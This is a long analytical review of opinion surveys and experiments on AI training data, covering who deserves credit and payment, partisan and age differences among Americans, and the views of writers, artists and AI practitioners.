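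### Who deserves the credit, and what a prize does to the answer

People who mind someone else profiting from a picture may have a view about who should profit instead. To find out, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, held an online AI art competition with 432 US residents. Ninety-five of them, the creators, made an image with DALL-E 3 and rated it, 169 made an image and then also rated images by four of the creators, and 168 only rated other people's images. The makers of the ten best images each won $25. Everyone first read that models like DALL-E 3 learn from "a dataset of human-created content".

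Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each of four parties was an author of the image. They then ticked everyone they thought should have the right to display and copy it.

| Party | Is it an author? (−3 strongly disagree, +3 strongly agree) | Should have commercial rights | Should have non-commercial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompt | +0.51 | over 60% | over 60% |
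| Artists whose work trained the model | +0.58 | about 50% | about 50% |
| The AI model | +0.03 | about 19% | about 27% |
| The company that developed the model | −0.48 | about 33% | about 41% |
| Anyone | not asked | about 9% | 58% to display, 47% to copy |

Participants supported the artists in the training data about as much as the person who typed the prompt, and much more than the company. Half would give those artists rights over a picture someone else generated, which in one respect goes further than the consent, credit and compensation that campaigners demand. But the support was mild, with an average of 0.58, between "neither agree nor disagree" and the first step of agreement. Participants could also select as many parties as they liked, so they could include the artists without excluding anyone else.

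The researchers point out that their introduction may have drawn more attention to the artists, and that any honest explanation of the technology has to mention the training data. Both points are fair, but because every participant read the same introduction, the study can't show how much difference it made. The team did vary participants' stake in the outcome.

When money depended on the answer, that stake led creators to score their own images almost two points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who had made no image scored the same images. The bias mostly disappeared on the hypothetical questions. Creators did not claim more rights than others gave them, and they rated themselves lower as authors than their competitors did. Lima and colleagues suggest that authorship may also bring blame if an image turns out to copy someone's work.

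One result deserves more attention than its borderline statistics suggest. Participants who had made an image had about half the odds of letting the artists whose work was used in training make commercial copies, compared with those who had not. If half of those who had made no image granted that right, about a third of the creators would have done so. Lima and colleagues tested many such comparisons, so this one could be a fluke, but it points in the direction that self-interest would predict. They also doubt whether participants would have shared a real prize with the artists, and propose testing this in a follow-up. Until that is done, the 50 per cent figure has the same weakness as a hypothetical poll question, because participants gave up nothing by answering.

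### Copyright as a rule against plagiarism

People's ideas about what copyright is for may explain why they credit the artists so readily. Lawyers and economists commonly describe copyright as an incentive to write, because exclusive rights let authors earn money from their books. But Lima and colleagues summarise earlier research in which the public thought the main purpose of intellectual property law, which includes copyright, was to prevent plagiarism.

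A plagiarist passes off someone else's work as their own, so naming the source removes the offence even if no money changes hands. Under the incentive theory, the harm is lost income, and a credit line repairs it only if it brings the author paying readers. This difference gives three ways to check whether the plagiarism idea explains the demand for credit.

The demand for credit in the Pew survey resembles the rules against plagiarism in three ways. First, almost as many people wanted credit for text in the style of a long-dead author as for a living one. The incentive theory gives no reason to credit long-dead authors, since they can't be encouraged to write more, but passing off their work is still plagiarism. Second, most respondents wanted credit even for population facts, which a student would also have to reference. Third, the demand for credit rose as the copy got closer to the original,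 and plagiarism also gets worse with closer copying.

The plagiarism account correctly predicts how the public behaved on all three, so it is a good explanation of the demand for credit. Another possible explanation is that people want sources named so that they can check whether a chatbot is right. That would explain the population facts better than plagiarism does, but it would not explain why so many people want credit given for an imitation of a novelist's style, where there is nothing to check.

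The plagiarism account explains the other demands much less well. Someone who cared only about plagiarism would accept a model trained on every novel in the world, provided it never passed off anyone's sentences as its own. But the British and Australian polls found large majorities for payment and for permission, and those questions were about what companies take, regardless of what their models produce. Half of the participants in the art competition gave the artists whose work was used for training rights as well as authorship. Bara's readers became more critical when there was money to be made. A rule against plagiarism could explain only part of this, because profiting makes plagiarism worse, but someone who profits from work they have properly credited hasn't broken the rule.

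The public therefore seems to have at least two concerns, honesty and fair shares. A developer could address the concern about honesty by naming its sources, but the concern about fair shares would remain.

### Honesty among the reasons

An American survey supports the idea that honesty matters in its own right. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) listed 100 things that people or organisations might do with AI or to it, from planning a party to launching nuclear weapons. The 589 participants matched the US population on sex, age and political affiliation, and each saw 12 of the 100. For each one, they ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

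The researchers used the share of people who ticked each box to predict the average rating. Their formula for organisations' uses of AI starts at 5.92 and adds or subtracts an amount for each quality. Here it is for letting AI make hiring decisions without human review:

| Quality | Share who ticked it | Weight | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.64 | −1.64 | −1.05 |
| Creates benefit | 0.45 | +1.05 | +0.47 |
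| Dishonest | 0.27 | −2.27 | −0.61 |
| Unnatural | 0.51 | −2.62 | −1.34 |
| Reduces accountability | 0.68 | −0.99 | −0.67 |

The total comes to 2.72, and the participants' actual average was 2.73. Few predictions are that close, but when the researchers predicted each item from a formula fitted to the other 99, the five qualities accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 per cent, so people are weighing more than harms and advantages.

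The 91.4 per cent figure describes averages over many people, which smooth out disagreement between them. In individual ratings, differences between the applications explained only 36.7 per cent of the variation. The 91.4 per cent figure may also be inflated because people who already dislike a use of AI may tick the bad qualities to match. To test for this, the researchers gave equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The qualities then predicted 46.6 per cent, which is much lower but still substantial.

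None of the 100 items is about training on other people's work. The closest in wording describes a company feeding false data to an AI system so that it gives biased results. It was among the least acceptable items, at 1.50, and 95 per cent called it dishonest. But that is an objection to deception, so it doesn't show what people think of training on novelists' work. Applying the model to training therefore takes some guesswork.

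Secrecy about training data may lower public approval by making a company seem dishonest. Suppose 20 per cent of people would tick "dishonest" for a company that announced which books it was training on, and 70 per cent for one that hid this. These shares are invented, but with the weight of −2.27 on dishonesty, the secrecy alone would lower the rating by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. On this reckoning, Anthropic's internal wish to keep its book scanning secret would have lowered its public approval separately from the scanning. A disclosure rule might then reduce some of the public's objection without requiring payment to anyone, but only if people found the practice tolerable once they knew about it.

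The model may also lack a quality that matters here. Eriksson and colleagues chose their five qualities from 12 candidates because those five best predicted reactions in a pilot study of 88 uses of AI. Few of those uses involved taking from one person to benefit another, so a quality describing that would have had little chance of being chosen. The formula does noticeably worse on one of the few that did, replacing a human worker because an AI does the job more efficiently. It predicts a rating of 4.05, but the actual rating was 3.68, which means people disliked this use more than the five qualities would suggest. A single miss proves little, but this is the item most like the novelist's complaint.

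### Acting differently when a machine is learning

All of these participants were giving opinions, but Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis studied what people do when the training data comes from them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair split costs that player money.

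*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five such studies. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to WashU's announcement, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who were told that their decisions would teach an AI how to play were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even at a cost to themselves, and they went on doing so afterwards. The researchers think people do this because they want to instil good habits in the machine.

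The follow-up, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), made the set-up more like a real consent form. Some participants could choose whether to let their answers train an AI for future players, and could read about how that would work. Most opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some people a brief notice and others a detailed one, and found that reading times and changes in behaviour were similar.

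Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may have been more conscientious to begin with and might have rejected unfair offers anyway. The 2024 studies, in which the researchers told people directly, make it more plausible that the information itself had some effect. Together, the studies suggest that people treat training as having consequences and will give up a little money over it, but only when they understand that it is happening.

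These experiments provide no direct evidence about objections to training, since most people agreed to it. Agreeing to donate a few choices in a game is also very different from agreeing to hand over a novel. The experiments are more useful as a warning about opt-in rules for personal data. If most people agree without reading the notice, a high consent rate shows little about what they would accept if they understood it, and longer notices may not help.

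### The missing comparison with a human reader

Defenders of AI training often say that a model, like any writer, reads widely and then produces something new. If the public accepted that comparison, it would probably object much less. None of these research teams tested the comparison by asking people to judge a person and a machine that had learned from the same works.

Some results bear on the comparison indirectly. Participants in the art competition read that models "learn patterns and relationships" from human work, and they still ranked the artists level with the person who wrote the prompt. The word "learn" evidently doesn't persuade people that the artists have no claim. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) found that artists get more credit for AI pictures when the AI has been personalised to them, although viewers don't find the pictures more beautiful. Credit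 apparently depends on whose material the machine uses as well as on its being a machine. However, *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* argues that appropriation, lost jobs and unclear copyright don't cover the full range of public reactions to AI art. If so, some people would still object even if a company had licensed every picture.

A proper test of why people object would be fairly simple to run. Participants would read about a learner that studied a thousand published novels and now writes thrillers in a similar style for sale. The learner would be a student in one version and an AI company's model in another. The researcher would also vary whether the books were bought or pirated, and whether the learner produces one thriller a year or ten thousand. If people condemned the student who used pirated books as harshly as the company that did, they would be objecting to the piracy. If they objected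 only when the learner produced ten thousand thrillers a year, they would be worried about the effect on the market, which a permission rule would address only indirectly. If they condemned the model even when its books were bought and it wrote only one thriller a year, they would be objecting to the use of a machine, and neither payment nor permission would do much to remove that objection.

### Would the objection fade with knowledge?

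AI developers could reply that most people have little idea how training works. People may imagine a program that stores books and pastes pieces together, believe that copyright covers facts and styles, and assume that a court would call the whole thing theft. Once they learn that a model is a file of numbers that mostly can't reproduce its sources, and that a US judge has ruled such training fair use, they might stop objecting. If so, lawmakers should be slow to base laws on a temporary misunderstanding.

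The premise is largely right, since polls and focus groups have found many people unsure of both the facts and the law. There is also some evidence that people accept AI more as they become familiar with it. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, participants with more experience of AI found its uses somewhat more acceptable. The correlation was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But people who like AI also use it more, so experience may be a result of acceptance as much as a cause.

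The experiment with the Sorolla imitations provides the most direct evidence on the other side because it randomly assigned who received the information. Learning how the model was trained made people more critical, which contradicts the simplest version of the developers' reply, that any accurate knowledge reassures people. *Opting In?* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion, since the people who became stricter about fairness were those who had read about the training.

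*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 197 people on whether each of ten possible uses of AI, such as an AI lawyer or medical adviser, should exist, and why. Those more familiar with AI ethics were less accepting. People who rejected a use were more likely to give a moral rule as their reason than to weigh costs and benefits. Someone who objects because of the costs might change their mind on learning that the costs are small, but someone who thinks it wrong to take things without asking has no reason to change on learning how well the result works. None of the ten uses involved a dispute over training data, and people who distrust AI may be more likely to read about its ethics, so the survey is at best supporting evidence on why people object to AI training.

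The developers still have a good answer to the Sorolla experiment. Its short text told people that the program learns from artists' pictures and can respond to an artist's name, but not that the program keeps few of those pictures or that the courts may allow the practice. A critic could say that people received only some of the relevant facts, and the ones most likely to provoke them. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to give different people different facts and see which raise acceptance and which lower it.

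But some of the facts are not reassuring. Someone who learns that models mostly do not memorise books might also learn that Llama 3.1 70B did memorise some, and the ruling that favoured training on purchased books also went against Anthropic over its library of pirated ones. Information about the law may also change people's views less than lawyers expect. News of the art market's approval hardly changed the moral ratings in Bara's second experiment, though a court's approval might have more influence.

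People would probably give up some of their beliefs if they understood copyright better, such as the idea that a summary of population facts needs a credit. They are less likely to give up the complaint that a company earned money from someone's work without asking, because it doesn't depend on a mistake. People who understand exactly how training works can still disagree about whether a writer is owed anything for it, as the lawyers on the two sides do.

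## Comparing views by party, age and AI use

Americans split by party over much of what their government does, so a politician considering siding with writers against AI companies will want to know whether they also split by party on this dispute. An issue is partisan to the extent that knowing someone's party helps predict their answer. One test is to compare the gap between the parties with the disagreement inside each one, and then with the gaps between young and old and between people who use AI and people who don't. Majorities in both parties don't rule out a partisan split, because support could be 95 per cent in one party and 55 per cent in the other.

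### Party gaps on data, on rules and on the president

Few pollsters have published figures that break down views on AI training data by party. In a 2024 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans said companies should not be allowed to train AI on the open internet, while 24 per cent of Democrats and 21 per cent of Republicans said they should.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults who were briefed on a proposal and shown arguments for and against it before giving their view. The proposal would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained their AI, with a summary of the data and how they obtained it. Seventy-seven per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats were in favour. Most people in both parties also found the arguments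 against it convincing, including the warning that government data breaches could expose companies' secrets.

Party differences are much larger on questions about the president. In *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, a gap of 7 points. Among the same respondents, 86 per cent of Democrats but only 18 per cent of Republicans disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 68 points. The published results don't name a sponsor, which is a reason for some caution about the question wording, though less about the difference between the two gaps.

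The size of a gap between the parties is easier to judge when compared with the disagreement within each party. A randomly chosen Democrat and Republican have a 73 per cent chance of differing on whether they disapprove of Trump's handling of AI. This is the sum of the chance that only the Democrat disapproves (0.86 × 0.82 = 0.705) and the chance that only the Republican does (0.14 × 0.18 = 0.025). Two random Democrats have only a 24 per cent chance of differing (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The table shows the same calculation for other questions, including two from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026.

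| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Two Democrats differ | Two Republicans differ | One of each differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should tell the government, on request, how they trained their AI (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) | 76% | 77% | 36% | 35% | 36% |
| Companies should not be allowed to train on the open internet (YouGov, 2024) | 43% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Safety should come before innovation (*Trump and AI*, 2026) | 80% | 73% | 32% | 39% | 36% |
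| AI will be bad for privacy and data security (Annenberg, 2026) | 74% | 65% | 38% | 46% | 43% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, 2026) | 80% | 58% | 32% | 49% | 45% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*, 2026) | 86% | 18% | 24% | 30% | 73% |

On the two questions about training data, a Democrat is about as likely to disagree with another Democrat as with a Republican. The gap between the parties is slightly larger on the privacy question, at 9 points. With 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, and allowing for weighting, the margin of error on that gap is about 7 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from trivial to moderate.

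It is harder to say whether views on regulating AI in general are partisan. When it published its first survey of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center said that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue", and majorities of both parties did say the government had done too little. But the gap between the parties was 22 points, which is not small. Republicans tend to be warier of regulation of any kind, and "regulate AI" could mean anything from testing for bioweapons to protecting children from chatbots, so this gap doesn't show that copyright is a party issue. Republicans are also divided among themselves, and two Republicans are more likely to differ on the question than a Republican and a Democrat are.

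The disclosure result has limits too. Companies would report to officials looking for faulty programs and breaches of privacy law, and novelists would not see the list. Respondents also had to choose a side. When they instead rated the proposal from 0 to 10, 65 per cent put it above 5, the point marked "just tolerable".

The polls described so far that asked directly about paying creators were British and Australian, so they can't show whether Americans differ by party. The poll in which 87 per cent of Trump voters wanted a permission rule covered only those voters. Jones reports that copyright protection was among the most bipartisan issues in the March 2026 survey for the same coalition of creators, but the text of the article gives no shares by party.

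Questions about personal data can divide voters along political lines. *UK Compass*, an undated piece of campaign advice about British politics, reports that voters who have stayed with the Labour Party tend to favour the health service sharing patient data with technology companies, while those who have left the party tend to oppose it. The evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to assume that agreement about novels and songs extends to medical records.

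### Age and use of AI

Annenberg breaks down each answer by age and by how often people had used AI in the past month. Heavy users are those who said "many times" or "almost every day". The question about the creative arts comes from the February to March survey of 1,330 adults, and the others come from the June to July survey.

| Critical answer | Democrats / Republicans | Non-users / heavy users | Under 30 / 65 and over |
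|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 74% / 65% | 68% / 69% | 72% / 64% |
| AI will be bad for the creative arts | 49% / 40% | 41% / 41% | 53% / 32% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% / 36% | 54% / 29% | 47% / 30% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% / 58% | 71% / 63% | 74% / 70% |

Differences between groups vary by question. AI use makes the most difference to people's general outlook, where non-users are 25 points more pessimistic than heavy users, and no difference to their views on privacy.

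Views on AI and the creative arts differ more than twice as much by age as by party. Annenberg didn't ask for reasons, so young people may be thinking about jobs, the quality of what AI makes, or artists whose work companies took without asking. The 53 per cent therefore doesn't show support for a permission rule.

Concern about AI varied less by age than by party in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults. Between 31 and 39 per cent of each generation were very concerned, compared with 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans. The party gap falls from 21 points to 11 if we add people who were somewhat concerned, so much of it is a difference in how strongly people are concerned.

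Support for the disclosure proposal varied more by education than by anything else, rising from 69 per cent among people with a high school education or less to 92 per cent among those with a postgraduate degree. Among age groups, it was highest at 35 to 44 (84 per cent) and lowest at 55 to 64 (65 per cent), with no steady trend. Support among independents was 61 per cent, well below that in both parties. Independents had also read and heard less about AI, so some may have been less willing to back a plan that was new to them.

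The British poll commissioned by the technology trade body CCIA found that AI users were friendlier to AI on policy questions. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports the sponsor's argument that the case for AI-friendly rules will therefore grow stronger as use grows. Annenberg's figures give this some support, since heavy users are 8 points less likely than non-users to want more regulation. But frequent users may have liked AI to begin with, so new users may not come to share their views. Use can also fall from one season to the next. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent, perhaps because schools and colleges were on holiday. People who feel they know more about AI aren't always less worried either. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, against 31 per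 cent of those who knew hardly anything.

### How views moved during 2026

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both surveys, which makes its comparison better than most. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent. Among Democrats it rose from 77 to 80 per cent and among Republicans from 53 to 58, so the party gap narrowed from 24 points to 22. Chance could account for all of these changes, as the 95 per cent interval for the overall change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7.

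Other pollsters found small rises too. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 61 per cent in March to 64 per cent in September, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026. Three rises in the same direction suggest that public support for regulation is slowly growing, though one rise of this size would mean little.

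Opinion on data centres moved much faster. Opposition to building one nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Data centres raise worries about electricity bills and water, so this result is not evidence about views on data use, but it does show that both parties can shift together quickly on an AI issue. Annenberg asked about privacy and the creative arts only once each in 2026, so it has no trend for the two questions closest to this subject.

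The parties may be beginning to diverge. In 2025, 84 per cent of Republicans wanted AI programs that make important decisions to pass a government test, and 82 per cent wanted government audits. By February 2026 these figures had fallen to 78 and 73 per cent, according to Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), while Democrats' support had barely changed. Republicans went from slightly more supportive of both ideas than Democrats to slightly less. The later survey may not have given people the same long briefing, which could explain part of the fall. In May, Axios (2026) reported that 44 per cent of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, against 35 per cent of Democrats, and suggested that Trump's embrace of the technology may have reassured his voters. The release on the 2026 survey includes no question about training data, so it gives no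 evidence on whether agreement on disclosure has also weakened.

### Why voters agree while their leaders differ

Democrats are keener than Republicans on regulating AI but have less faith in the government to do it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. According to figures cited by The Washington Times (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party, had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. This gap in trust is hardly surprising under a Republican president.

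Support for a rule may also depend on who proposes it. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US group that favours stronger rules, asked about AI safety checks in several ways (*AI Toplines*, 2026). One question described testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies, and 65 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats supported it. Another asked people to choose between voluntary and required review without mentioning the current administration, and 62 per cent of Republicans and 70 per cent of Democrats chose required review. The questions differ in other respects, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, if a president championed or attacked a permission rule for creators, the one-point gap on disclosure might be a poor guide to how the parties would respond.

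Unlike ordinary voters, leaders also have donors to keep and rival governments to worry about, which gives them reasons to oppose AI regulation. Jones describes competition with China as one of the main drivers of American AI policy, perhaps the main one, and AI companies cite it when lobbying for few restrictions. The White House's 2025 AI plan opposed regulation on similar grounds.

Agreement among voters makes a law less risky for politicians to support, but it also gives them less to gain. A Republican who votes for a disclosure rule is unlikely to anger most Republicans. But a party wins votes on an issue when people think it would do better than the other party, and in early 2026 many voters saw no such difference. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll in which 33 per cent called both parties inadequate on AI policy and another 24 per cent saw little difference between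 them. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51 per cent of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46 per cent the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error.

By September, Rasmussen Reports described a significant Democratic advantage on the issue. If that advantage lasts, Democrats have more reason to introduce bills. Republican leaders could then propose similar bills or oppose the Democratic ones, and opposing them would be the most likely way to turn a view shared by both parties into a partisan one. Their choice will depend partly on how much voters care, which these party gaps don't measure.

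Congress often fails to act on such agreement. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds? 2026* (2026) lists 106 policies that majorities of both parties support, most of them based on existing bills or executive proposals. The list exaggerates how much Americans agree, because the researchers chose policies that had already won support from both sides in earlier surveys. But it is good evidence that bipartisan support alone doesn't produce laws. On average, respondents in the competitive states and districts thought that about 35 per cent of federal politicians' decisions match what most Americans would decide.

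## Comparing creators, AI practitioners and the general public

Americans' party affiliation hardly predicts their views on AI training data. Their occupation might predict them better, because some people have money at stake. Creators sell the kind of work that developers copy, AI practitioners earn their living from AI systems, and most other people do neither. If these groups disagreed sharply, a government that consulted only one would get a misleading answer.

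### Practitioners and the public

In a 2025 survey for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent". Most people in both groups were against this, but practitioners were more divided. Of the practitioners, 64 per cent were against and 31 per cent in favour, compared with 90 per cent and 4 per cent of the public.

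The paper describes this as opposition to training on copyrighted material, but the question didn't mention copyright. Its examples were social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, so some respondents may have been thinking of their own posts and answering partly about privacy.

Loakman and Lin recruited a non-random sample through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit, contacts in industry and SurveySwap, where people fill in one another's questionnaires, and they encouraged everyone to pass the survey on. People with strong feelings about AI are more likely to click on a link about it. Reddit users have more reason than most to object to AI data use, because Reddit licenses their posts to Google. The survey reached few older people, and 30 per cent of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. Even with a random sample, the margin of error on the practitioners' 31 per cent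 would be about 10 points, since only about 24 people gave that answer.

A larger survey suggests that recruitment distorted the public's answers more than the practitioners'. University College London's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers from the summer of 2024, more than 4,000 of them according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25 per cent of those working in industry thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20 per cent of the British public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need the original creator's explicit permission.

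The gap between practitioners and the public is 5 points in the London survey and 27 in Loakman and Lin's. Practitioners' answers were fairly close in the two surveys (25 and 31 per cent), so most of the difference comes from the public's answers (20 and 4 per cent). YouGov's 2024 American poll also found 20 per cent in favour of letting companies train AI. Loakman and Lin's volunteers were probably much more hostile to training than the general public, and the true gap is probably nearer to 5 points than to 27. The wording of their question may also have widened the gap, because it draws attention to the missing consent.

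Both of their groups were also more pessimistic about AI in general than Pew's 2024 US respondents. Among the public, 10 per cent expected AI to be good for society in the long term, compared with 17 per cent in Pew's survey. Among practitioners, the figures were 33 and 56 per cent. Some of the gap may be a difference between Europeans and Americans, but a gap like this would also appear if worried people were more likely to respond.

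### What British writers want

The largest survey of creators, by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), received 13,574 responses between 27 June and 16 August 2024, about 3 per cent of them from people representing a writer's estate. ALCS collects money for British writers when others reuse their work. Its report, *A Brave New World?*, found that 91 per cent thought companies should ask their permission before training on their work, 96 per cent would want payment even without credit, and 87 per cent would want credit.

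The survey's best-known figure is that only 7 per cent had given permission. That is 73 of the 1,046 people who said that, to their knowledge, AI models had trained on their work. These 73 said that they or their publisher had agreed, while 793 said they hadn't and 180 didn't know. At least 46 of the 73 were academics. Because 77 per cent of all respondents didn't know whether anyone had used their work, the 7 per cent describes only a small group who believed they knew, and it can't show how often companies ask permission.

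Only 71 per cent were concerned about AI training on their work, so at least a fifth of all respondents did not report concern but still wanted companies to ask them. One writer valued the right to refuse more than payment. Another thought that anyone "(or anything)" should be free to read an author's books and learn from them.

ALCS also found that 81 per cent would join a collective licence. The question assumed that ALCS could secure payment and that licensing each work separately wasn't viable, so it measures support for a second-best solution. ALCS would run the licence and had an interest in a high number. According to The Bookseller, ALCS launched the results in Parliament in December 2024 as part of creators' lobbying over copyright. Publishers Weekly reported that 72 per cent wanted to keep a right to opt out, which makes the licence less attractive to developers because they would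 be paying for a collection that writers could leave.

The table compares the share of each group that would let companies train AI without asking permission. The questions differ, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Who answered | Would let companies train without asking |
|---|---|
| British writers, 2024 | 3% |
| Volunteers from the public, mostly European, 2025 | 4% |
| British public | 20% |
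| US adults, 2024 | 20% |
| AI researchers in industry, 2024 | 25% |
| Volunteer AI practitioners, mostly European, 2025 | 31% |

Other creators' organisations report similar results. In 2023 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, found that 96 per cent of authors opposed training on their work without explicit consent, according to *FicSim* (2025). *Freelance journalists want control over AI using their work, survey reveals* (Waugh, 2025) reports that freelance members of Britain's National Union of Journalists also object to training on their work, and that most want payment. Publishers that sign deals with AI companies don't usually share the money with freelancers, so requiring developers to ask the copyright owner for permission might do little for freelancers.

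People choose whether to answer such surveys, and one study allows a rough estimate of how much that can shift a result. *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) surveyed 137 fiction writers, starting from the first author's own online circles. Sixty-three per cent of respondents were LGBTQ+ and 62 per cent were disabled or neurodivergent, compared with 12 and 11 per cent in an Authors Guild survey. Among writers in both groups, 72 per cent called the effects of generative AI very negative, against 52 per cent of the rest and about 60 per cent overall. If the sample had matched the Authors Guild survey, at most 11 per cent would have been in both groups and the overall figure would have been about 54 per cent, so the recruitment added about six points. Even an error three times that size would leave a large majority of the ALCS writers wanting permission.

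The writers' demands also don't depend on disliking AI. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, novelists called for informed consent and fair payment, although 80 per cent agreed that AI benefits parts of society. A third used it in their own writing process, mostly for tasks such as looking things up.

### Artists who don't want the money

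American artists in one survey were much less united about payment than the ALCS figure of 96 per cent suggests creators are. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reports this result, using data from *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024). The earlier study surveyed 459 artists, and the later paper uses the responses of the 252 who were practising in the United States, mostly painters and photographers. The survey asked what type of compensation they would consider fair.

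| Answer | Artists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No payment, but no for-profit use | 56 | 22% |
| Would give their work freely | 50 | 20% |
| A share of the model developers' revenue | 27 | 11% |
| None of the options listed | 25 | 10% |
| A flat fee | 22 | 9% |
| A share of any profit | 20 | 8% |
| A share of revenue from derivative works | 17 | 7% |
| No profit needed | 13 | 5% |
| No profit for anyone | 12 | 5% |
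| Something else, including a tax on AI | 10 | 4% |

Just over half of the artists (131) chose an answer that would bring them no money, and only about a third (86) chose a fee or a share. The two surveys asked different questions. ALCS asked whether writers would want payment, which they could say yes to without giving anything up, while the artists had to pick the fairest arrangement from a list that included giving their work away. ALCS members are also likely to care about fees, since they belong to a society that collects fees for them.

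Of the artists who didn't want money, 68 wanted no commercial use or no profit for anyone, which would exclude most AI companies more firmly than a price would. Another 63 seemed to ask for nothing in return. A collective licence with a standard fee would suit the third of artists who wanted payment, but it would also pay the 63 who hadn't asked for money and allow the commercial use or profit that the 68 objected to.

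The same artists agreed much more on disclosure. Eighty-one per cent thought developers should have to disclose in detail what art and images they train on, and 9 per cent disagreed. They were split over whether an AI picture in an artist's style should belong to that artist, with 44 per cent for and 36 per cent against. Sixty-one per cent saw AI as a threat to art workers, yet 46 per cent saw it as a positive development for art, and 55 artists held both views. Only 18 people gave the most common combination of answers across the survey. They thought that AI is both a threat and a good thing, that developers should disclose their sources, and that artists should own imitations of their style, and they would donate their own work for free.

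Interviews help explain why creators hold such mixed views. Almost all of the 20 creative workers who spoke to Kyi and colleagues wanted companies to ask before using their work, and all wanted compensation, but many with employers thought their salary already covered work they did for the company. Several cared much more about their personal projects. One product designer said he wouldn't mind a company training on his work designs, but would be "mad" if it used his own. Some interviewees didn't want credit because they weren't famous enough for it to matter, because they thought their employer should have it, or because they didn't want their name attached to whatever the model produced. Some of the ALCS writers gave that last reason too.

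The interviews also show why consenting once may not be enough. One software engineer was comfortable with AI learning from his code while the tools were weak, but would be more reluctant once they could threaten his job. Since the interviews, AI has come to write most of the leading labs' code. An engineer who agreed then may well refuse now, but developers can't easily remove his code's influence from a model already trained on it. Another interviewee said that employees couldn't really refuse, because the company owned their code.

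Small projects can ask each creator individually. For *FicSim*, a dataset of fan fiction, researchers contacted every writer through the site that hosts the stories, explained the project and let them withdraw later. A company collecting trillions of tokens couldn't do this by hand, and many owners would never reply.

Suriyakumar, Menell and colleagues (2024), in *The Revealed Preferences of Pre-authorized Licenses and Their Ethical Implications*, study creators' choices instead of asking for their views. They look at the licences people most often attach to images under Creative Commons, a set of free standard licences, and to code on GitHub, where programmers share software. Choosing a licence has real consequences, which is an advantage over a survey answer. But people who use open licences have already decided to share, so they are probably more generous than other creators. Many also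 chose their licences before they could have considered generative AI. A photographer who in 2012 let others reuse a picture in return for credit wasn't agreeing to its use in a system that removes the credit.

### What creators charge for their name

People can ask for both credit and payment in a poll, so polls can't show how much of one they would give up for the other. Kantorowicz, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Nahmias (2025) measured this trade-off in *The price of creativity* with a conjoint experiment. In this method, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, which lets researchers work out how much each feature affects the choice.

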